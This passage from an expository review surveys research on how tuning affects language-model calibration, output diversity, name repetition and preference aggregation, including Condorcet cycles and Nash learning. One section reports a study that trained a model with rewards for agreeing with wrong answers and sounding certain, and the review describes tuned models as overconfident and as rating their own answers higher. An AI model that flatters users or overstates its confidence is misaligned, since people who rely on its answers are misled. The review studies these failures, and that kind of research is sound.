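More recently, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence.

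| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning raised the ECE by 15.8 points on average. Most of this increase (13.1 points) appeared even when the researchers prompted the tuned models like base models, without the chat format. The worst result, for Gemma 3 4B, is about what a model would get if it were certain of every answer and right 58% of the time.

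All six models also became more accurate, which helps a reader who only wants the top answer and doesn't need calibrated confidence. If the reader also relies on the confidence, a better test is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and both accuracy and calibration affect the score. It got worse for all six models, rising from an average of 0.15 to 0.23, because the overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy.

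The RLHF formula is one reason to expect overconfidence, because a small beta can turn even a modest preference into near-certainty. Xiao and colleagues propose that this tendency to favor one option carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, though. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models became overconfident on MMLU after training on example answers alone. The six-model comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages because it includes each model only before and after all of its tuning.

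The damage also varies a lot. In every family in the table, the larger model was better calibrated after tuning than the smaller one. An older paper, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), reports a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on US medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar level were right only 55%.

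Further reward training may do little extra damage to calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. Despite the title, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 9.7 to 10.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The starting model often corrected the planted errors, so it seems to have had instruction training already. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of reward training, not the effect of tuning a base model. The reward training was also short.

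There is little calibration data on the strongest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Confidence in a meaning

Outside multiple-choice exams, most answers can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one string isn't the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 responses give Paris, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer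 is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence.

Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the very small ones. Many tuned models were not, and those that were not were usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of preference training by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained on example answers and then with DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

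Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a model gives its most probable meaning 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, its average loss on the choice between that meaning and all others is 0.696 nats. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training on text should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can estimate how likely each meaning is before it starts to write. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They conjecture that training does find these improvements, and their experiments support this.

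The losses used in RLHF and DPO do not directly reward calibration. They reward raising the probability of a preferred response relative to another. Apart from the pull toward the reference model, nothing in them lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 60% when such answers are right 60% of the time. A tuned model could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

Reasoning also upset calibration, and in base models it did so in the opposite direction, making them underconfident. When these models worked through school mathematics step by step, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. This happened because the models couldn't predict which answer they would reach before they wrote out the steps. Preference training therefore isn't the only way to lose calibration, and the share of reasoning traces that agree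 on an answer isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

Tuning may also make confidence depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave Llama 2 several paraphrases of each question. Pooling the paraphrases hardly improved the base model's calibration, so the base model was already well calibrated on single wordings. The chat version's answers varied more across paraphrases than the base model's did.

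### Asking a model how sure it is

If token probabilities have become unreliable, a user can ask the model to state its confidence. Most users see only the text, so they have no alternative. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Their own results are less encouraging. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the proposed answer, asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and repeated this for the other three options. When the models gave percentages, the average ECE was 39 points for the base versions and 61 for the tuned ones. When they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", it was 34 for the base versions and 50 for the tuned ones. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, because three of every four proposed answers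 were wrong. A model that replied "85%" every time would have an ECE of 60 points. But the test does show that tuned models greatly overestimate how likely wrong answers are to be correct.

The models rated answers highest when the answers appeared to be their own. The researchers placed the same proposed answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, and ratings in words were 27 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduced the calibration error without any training. But most of the proposed answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence overall would have appeared to improve calibration. The change might help less with a model whose answers are usually right.

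Some newer models' stated confidence is more accurate. Scale, a company that runs AI benchmarks, asked OpenAI's models for their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The o1 model from December 2024 answered 8.0% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 93%. Its successor, o3, answered 20.3% correctly, with an average of 55%. o3 was still far too confident, but the gap fell from 85 points to 35, so overconfidence in words isn't a fixed consequence of tuning.

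### Repairing calibration

The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, in which developers raise the temperature until confidence matches accuracy on a set of test questions. This keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

Xiao and colleagues compared it with brief further training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, in which the model learned to give the correct letter. They used four models already trained with RLHF or DPO. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same sources.

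| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The extra training also raised accuracy by one to four points. Its advantage over temperature scaling was less clear on a different set of science questions, where it did much better for OLMo and Mistral but slightly worse for the other two models. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which did reasonably well in their tests.

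The repair did little harm to the models' other abilities. When GPT-4 compared the repaired models' chat answers with the originals', the repaired versions won between 46% and 62% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also report a score that they define in the same way as ranking accuracy, but elsewhere they describe the model as choosing between two responses, so the exact procedure is uncertain. For the Llama model, this score rose from 73.0% to 74.6% while the ECE fell by 17 points. If the score does measure ranking accuracy, calibration on exam questions is largely separate from the ranking of whole responses, and developers can fix calibration without disturbing the ranking.

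Other repairs are applied during instruction training or to the finished model. Label smoothing trains a model to give each correct token a probability slightly below 100%, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* found that using it during instruction training reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Sahoo adjusted the finished model's four option probabilities with a correction fitted to 200 questions, which cut the ECE by 40% to 64% in all three versions tested, including the one with no extra training. *DiCal* (2026) also corrects a tuned model's confidence without changing its parameters, and warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

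All of these results except *DiCal*'s are for multiple-choice questions, where the confidence in an answer is its share of the probability across four known options. For an open question, such as how to stop a nosebleed, a developer would first have to decide which answers count as the same and which count as correct.

### Predicting other people's text

A model can be well calibrated on exam questions and still be poor at estimating how common a text is. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured this second ability in *Predicting vs. Acting* by comparing the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models with that of their preference-trained versions. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The texts included web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, newly published news and conversations with chat assistants.

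The tuned models predicted every kind of text worse. This is unsurprising for news, which tuning doesn't target, but more surprising for the assistant conversations. The replies in those conversations, however, came from people and other models. A tuned model that mostly answers in one way will give replies written differently a low probability, even if they are good.

Li and colleagues then trained both versions of each model further on the same kinds of text. The tuned models still predicted such text less well, so the loss is more than a surface change that a little more training removes.

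A model with poor perplexity may still rank tokens in the right order but exaggerate their probabilities, which a higher temperature would fix. To test this, the researchers counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the correct one at the end of a story passage, a measure that depends only on the order.

| Model | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.6 | 10.0 |
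| Llama 2 70B | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Tuning had also made the ranking worse. One would expect this if the new ranking partly reflects what a good assistant would write next, which is often a poor guide to how a novelist ends a paragraph.

On the tuned models' own text, the most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the tuned models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'. An editor who used a tuned model to look for clichés would therefore find phrases that the model itself tends to produce, which may not be the ones that people overuse.

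### Does acting require self-prediction?

Li and colleagues argue that this loss may be unavoidable. An answer of several hundred words is coherent only if its later parts fit its earlier ones. To plan such an answer, a model must be able to predict what it will write later, so it should avoid continuations that make the rest hard to predict. A model that predicts real documents must instead preserve all their uncertainty. They conclude that a model with limited capacity can't be the best at both planning long answers and predicting documents.

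Part of this is clearly right. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 1,000-token answer goes wrong 63% of the time. It therefore makes sense for a model that acts to avoid the improbable tokens that a faithful predictor would sometimes produce.

There is also some direct evidence that tuned models plan ahead. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the tokens one to three steps ahead in a model's own text better from a tuned model's internal state than from a base model's. They also drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. Even after they adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used equally varied vocabulary, a tuned model's answers to the same prompt tended to share long phrases in the same order. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt. The researchers see these phrases as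 a kind of outline that keeps the answer on course.

But self-prediction only requires a model to stick to its outline within one answer, not to use the same outline every time. A writer could pick one of ten outlines at random and then follow it closely. The choice adds 2.3 nats of uncertainty to the whole answer, or about 0.005 nats per token in a 500-token answer. Almost every token would still be predictable, even though the answers would differ. So the argument can explain the 0.9 on the top token, but not why 100 separate answers share an outline. The reward's push towards a single best response explains that better.

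The argument also leaves open whether one model can do both jobs in different contexts. A model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so it could in principle concentrate them on a few responses when it answers a question and spread them over many continuations when it continues a newspaper article. Whether a model has the capacity for both is an empirical question. Li and colleagues tested two model families from 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge that they covered few models and methods. They suggest that a system could instead consult a separate predictor when it needs one.

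### Matching the spread of people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) partly tests whether the loss is necessary by using a different kind of tuning. It collects more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, such as predicting how a particular person will answer a survey, writing poems in some format, or drawing numbers from a distribution. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, using the ordinary text-prediction objective. Since it can't know which output comes next, it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs.

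They trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way, then compared the results on new tasks with the original base models and the developers' own tuned versions. The table gives averages over the three families. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one, and is zero when they match.

| | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
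|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, given a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The developers' tuned versions matched the real distributions worse than the base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing balls from an urn. The first row makes the base models look better than they are, because it counts only the probability on valid answers. Without examples, the base models put about half of their probability on something else, so a pollster using one would have to discard many invalid answers.

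Tuning made Gemma only slightly less accurate at predicting survey answers, but its probabilities became much less reliable. Given a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, the base model predicted the next one correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned model 40.4%. ECE rose from 1.5 to 22.3 points, and average loss from 1.50 to 4.10 nats, about the loss from spreading probability equally over 60 possible answers. The loss was this high because the tuned model was so confident in its wrong predictions, which would also make its probabilities a very poor guide for betting.

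Again, tuning did not always do harm. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks for which Sorensen and colleagues report calibration, which fits Xiao and colleagues' impression of the official Llama. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models know the distributions of real populations. In every family, tuned models did at least as well as base models, though all of them did badly.

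Spectrum Tuning shows that a model can follow a description and give mostly valid answers while keeping a realistic spread. It also works on models that have already lost that spread. When Sorensen and colleagues started from the developers' tuned versions instead of the base models, the divergence fell to the same 0.069. The loss on free text remained about 5% higher than when they started from base models, so Li and colleagues may be right that some predictive ability is hard to recover.

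The method doesn't produce a better assistant. On general benchmarks, the resulting models performed about as well as base models and worse than the developers' tuned versions. They also often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether giving the best single answer and giving a realistic spread of answers conflict so much that developers will need separate models for the two.

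### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Tuned models may still hold information about distributions that their samples don't reflect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, one choice per request, and it chose A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to write down the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

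The error measure was *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Between a 100/0 split and a 70/30 split, it is 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. Rewording the request, pointing out the bias and asking for step-by-step reasoning all left the sampling error above 0.4. A higher temperature couldn't help much either. On some tasks the leading option was 14 nats ahead, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

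Tuning made sampling worse in all three families whose versions could be compared. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. OLMo 2's developers have released every stage of the model, which made it possible to follow the change step by step.

| OLMo 2 after | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.236 |
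| Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Preference training accounts for less than half of the total increase, and each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what DPO would do on its own. Extra training does not in itself cause the increase, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, sampled slightly better than its base model.

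The 0.03 for describing came from prompts that stated the distributions, so the model only needed to repeat them. A fairer test used 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, where the model had to know the distribution of answers. The common way to simulate a poll is to give a model 100 invented personas, described by age, sex, race, education, income and party, and collect one answer from each. This method's average error against the real results was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the distribution of Americans' answers reduced the error to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, describing had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for sampling from personas.

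The personas were inaccurate partly because their answers hardly varied. When the researchers asked each persona the same question 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs got the same answer every time. A single person might be that consistent, but each persona represents everyone who shares six characteristics, and those people disagree. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between personas reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

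So a pollster who uses a tuned model should ask it to state the distribution of answers, much as verbalized sampling does for jokes and poems. This also supports letting response probabilities follow preference, since a model could use them to choose good answers and state frequencies in words when asked. That argument holds only where the stated frequencies are accurate, and an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers are misplaced.

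Descriptions also vary from model to model. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers of various ages and levels of education were to fly from a given airport to each of 300 others. When asked repeatedly, each model soon settled on the same few top destinations, but these differed between models. Even among Llama models of different sizes, the divergence was between 0.36 and 0.50, more than any change in the prompt produced within a single model, and two sizes named the same top five destinations less than 13% of the time. The researchers had no record of real travellers' choices for comparison, but at most one of these descriptions can be right, and a user can't tell which from a model's consistency.

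## Observation: sameness of answers and disagreement among people

Models disagreed about where travellers fly, but they give much the same answers to many open questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) started with 26,070 real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers and no single right one. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) reports that 58% of the requests were for creative content and 15.2% for brainstorming.

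The researchers had 25 models write 50 answers to each request in a test set. Single models kept repeating themselves, and different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. For each request, the researchers also took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own style, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models, and for some requests they came from more than ten.

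Eight is high, but if all 25 models drew their answers from a single shared distribution, the 50 would come from about 22 of them. The models therefore overlap a lot but are not interchangeable. The study also has no comparable answers from people, many of whom would compare time to a river. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they list training text, alignment and memorization as possibilities.

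### Scores where people disagree

Most preference datasets keep only one label per pair, so they don't show when people disagree. For each of 50 requests, Jiang and colleagues had people rate 15 responses on a five-point scale and compare 10 pairs of responses. They collected 25 judgements for each response and each pair, 31,250 in all. People often disagreed about which response was better.

The researchers then compared the average ratings with three kinds of score: each response's perplexity under 56 language models, scores from six reward models, and ratings from four models acting as judges. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, so the first comparison tests whether length-normalized probabilities follow human ratings. All three kinds of score tracked the ratings less well among responses of similar quality and among those on which people disagreed most.

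Some of this drop would occur even if the scores were equally good everywhere. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.6, scores that matched it perfectly would have a correlation of 0.95 with the average ratings. If the standard deviation of quality were only 0.2, the correlation would fall to 0.71. Selecting responses that people disagree about probably also narrows the range, since these tend to have middling averages. The results show that scores are least reliable where a ranking needs fine distinctions, but they don't establish that contested answers are especially difficult for models.

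Jiang and colleagues are more concerned about training. When people like two answers equally on average, a reward model may still score one higher, and training then favours that answer for no good reason.

### A fifth of the characters

Repeated names are easier to count than repeated ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, about the rate that 14 equally common names would produce.

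Parents' naming choices don't fully explain this. Leo is the most common name in the French birth register, but it accounts for 0.7% of births, compared with 16.6% of characters in the French stories. In each of the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names reduced repetition, but other names then became frequent, such as Hemlock for one model. Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. The share of English names that appear in the US register fell from 52% to 20%.

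Keeping count of the names already used cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chose the most probable set in which every name made up less than 2% of those used so far, both in that run and in the model's ordinary stories.

Readers barely noticed the improvement. Three people, one of whom was an author, compared stories without knowing which method had produced each one. In 12 comparisons with ordinary stories, the majority found the new names more natural in six and the old names more natural in two, and the other four were ties. On creativity, the ordinary stories won seven of the ten comparisons that had a winner. The test was small, and neither result is statistically significant.

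There is little reason to expect a clearer result, because a story about a woman called Elara is a problem only when someone reads fifty like it. A preference pair shows two responses to one prompt, so it contains almost no information about such repetition. A model could rank every pair of stories as readers do and still use the same few names, just as it could do so without making half of its characters women.

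### Variety lost at different stages, and too much of it

Preference training may contribute to this sameness, since people slightly prefer typical text, but training on examples can also cause it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

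| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety while learning from 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, leaving little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from a broader range of sources, so more of its loss came during DPO. Models that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average.

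Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when variety disappears. This is plausible, but the Instruct version started from the Think version after its first stage, so part of the difference may come from retraining a model whose answers had already become less varied. In the Think version's stories, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so word variety alone would have made the model seem more inventive.

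Some models are more varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, two of them agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If a model answers 98 to 2, two of its answers agree 96% of the time, for a ratio of about 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more uniform than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied.

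The researchers tested four tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On opinion surveys, three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. For programming, the researchers compared the structure of programs and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were too uniform, and both Qwen models were too varied. However, the human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid code, so some of the extra variety may have been mistakes.

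Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, and about 3,000 survey answers were enough to bring them within 10%. This fits the success of Spectrum Tuning in restoring a realistic spread. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the spread can be. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the chance of a match, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

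So a model that predicts people's answers nearly perfectly must also have nearly the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still predict the answers badly. If people split 70 to 30 and a model answers 30 to 70, the ratio of its variety to theirs is exactly 1, although it has the majority wrong.

### Sixty to forty

A developer who knows how human preferences are split still doesn't know how often each answer should appear. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X and 40% prefer Y, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. If probabilities equal choice shares, X gets 60%. Under the RLHF optimum with a beta of 0.1, the odds of X over Y are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so X gets about 98%. Both models rank X above Y, so the developer can't use the ranking ideal to choose between them.

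The difference matters to the people who ask. The table covers the case in which each person sees one response and the program has no data identifying the person's group.

| Rule | Chance of X | X's supporters who get X | Y's supporters who get Y | Everyone who gets the response they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to choice shares | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| RLHF, beta 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 60% |
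| Always the majority's choice | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Matching the shares helps the minority a great deal, but the majority loses more in total. A developer who wants to satisfy as many users as possible would always show X, while one who thinks that no large group should almost always get the answer it likes less might accept an eight-point drop in the share of satisfied users.

### Preference matching

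Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue for the first row, a goal they call *preference matching*. They want a response's probability to equal its choice share, and so be proportional to $e^{r}$. They ask for this only on prompts that have no single correct answer and on which opinions or tastes differ.

They object that in ordinary RLHF the reference model distorts the result even when the reward is perfect. With a beta of 1 and a flat reference model, X gets its 60%. X ends up with 14% if the reference model starts at 90 to 10 in favour of Y, and 93% if it starts at 90 to 10 in favour of X. In the extreme case, the reference model gives one response nearly all the probability and training can't recover the other, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*.

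To remove the distortion, they look for a term $R$ that depends only on a response's own probability and makes the choice shares the best solution. They maximize the average of $r + R(\pi)$. At the maximum, the derivative for each response must satisfy

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

Matching requires $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and solving for $R$ gives

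$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms add the same amount whatever the probabilities are, so only $-\log \pi$ matters. Its average is the entropy. The method is therefore reward plus an entropy bonus, as in *Beyond RLHF*, but with the weight on the bonus fixed at 1.

In this form it runs into the problem that worthless strings vastly outnumber good ones. An early version trained from a 1.3-billion-parameter model produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability is at least some threshold $\alpha$. Below the threshold, they use the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The optimal weights are then

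$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{r(x,y)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \ge \alpha \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gibberish stays rare because its total reference probability is small, and responses above the threshold appear in proportion to their choice shares.

The tested thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.5, are far too high for complete answers of 100 tokens or more, so they presumably applied to single tokens. At most three candidates for the next token can reach a threshold of 0.3. The proof is about complete responses, so it doesn't directly apply to that procedure.

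For pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B, the divergence between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match. A model would score 1.57 if it put all its relative probability on a response that the reward model predicted only 21% of people would prefer. It would score 0.02 if it gave 50-50 probabilities where the reward model predicted a 60-40 split. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

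A deeper problem with matching exact strings is that a view gets more total probability if it has more good wordings. Suppose people prefer any wording of view X to any wording of view Y by 60 to 40, but X has 10 good wordings and Y has 30. The total weights are then 10 × 0.6 = 6 for X and 30 × 0.4 = 12 for Y, so the minority's view appears in two thirds of the answers. To match opinions, a developer would first have to group the wordings by view, which raises the same difficulties as ranking meanings. The same problem affects the evidence for preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability in a pair to one response, and they suspect that differences in length explain much of this. If so, a lopsided pair needn't mean that either opinion was rare.

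Even when the grouping is clear, there are good reasons to give the majority's answer every time. Random choice doesn't match answers to the people who want them, so it gives Y to 40% of X's supporters and X to 60% of Y's. If people's tastes depend on something the program can find out, asking the user would satisfy nearly everyone. And if the minority is mistaken, like the people who would tilt their heads back for a nosebleed, there is no reason to give its answer.

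Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A 90 to 10 split in preferences has different consequences for the chain than a 20 to 80 split. The chain needs to know the percentages, and a single answer drawn at random in those proportions would tell it very little.

### When the majority goes in a circle

So far there has been a majority order to follow. With three responses and three voters, there may not be one:

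- Ana ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Ben ranks them Y, Z, X.
- Cleo ranks them Z, X, Y.

Ana and Cleo prefer X to Y. Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z. Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, so a model that ranked responses by majority preference would need

$$\pi(X) > \pi(Y) > \pi(Z) > \pi(X)$$

which is impossible. Any strict order of the three goes against at least one majority, and equal probabilities fail to express any of them. No one here is confused, and a model could rank the responses perfectly for Ana alone. The circle, known as a *Condorcet cycle*, appears only when their preferences are combined.

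Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no comparison is tied, a set of scores that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Probabilities are one kind of score, so the weakest form of the ranking ideal is achievable under the same condition. Checking every group of three responses is enough to detect a cycle, because the responses in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves.

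How common are they? Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. With $n$ responses and at least three raters who each pick a ranking at random, they prove that

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The same holds for a fixed number of raters if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the differences in underlying strength stay within a fixed range.

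Cycles may be less of a threat than these theorems suggest. In the second case, they arise because a limited panel puts some nearly equal responses in the wrong order. In a large enough population, every majority would follow the responses' strengths, so responses of different strengths would form no cycles. The theorems also give little information about the size of the majorities in a cycle, and a cycle of 51% majorities among good answers hardly matters. Cycles do occur in real data, but none of these studies has measured how often cycles with large majorities occur among chatbot answers.

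A reward model can't learn a cycle however much data it has, because it gives each response a single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, trained such models on deliberately cyclic preferences, and the models did about as well as guessing. Their own model, which gives each response a list of numbers, was nearly always right. In its simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log odds that people prefer one response to another equal the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If X, Y and Z are at 0°, 120° and 240°, the model predicts that people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each with 70% probability. A developer who can predict a cycle must still decide what the language model should say.

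### Mixed policies

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, approaches this as a game. Two models answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the response that people prefer. The goal is a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With Ana, Ben and Cleo, a model that always answered X would lose two thirds of the time to one that always answered Z. A model that gives each response a third of the time loses to any opponent at most half the time. Voting theorists call this solution a *maximal lottery*, a random choice that no other choice or lottery beats on average.

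Equal probabilities suit this balanced case. Suppose instead that 20% of people rank the responses like Ana, 45% like Ben and 35% like Cleo. Then 55% prefer X to Y, 65% prefer Y to Z, and 80% prefer Z to X. The unbeatable mixture gives X 30%, Y 60% and Z 10%. Against this mixture, X faces Y 60% of the time and leads by 10 points (55% to 45%), and it faces Z 10% of the time and trails by 60 points (20% to 80%). The weighted lead and deficit cancel (0.6 × 10 = 0.1 × 60), as they do for Y and Z.

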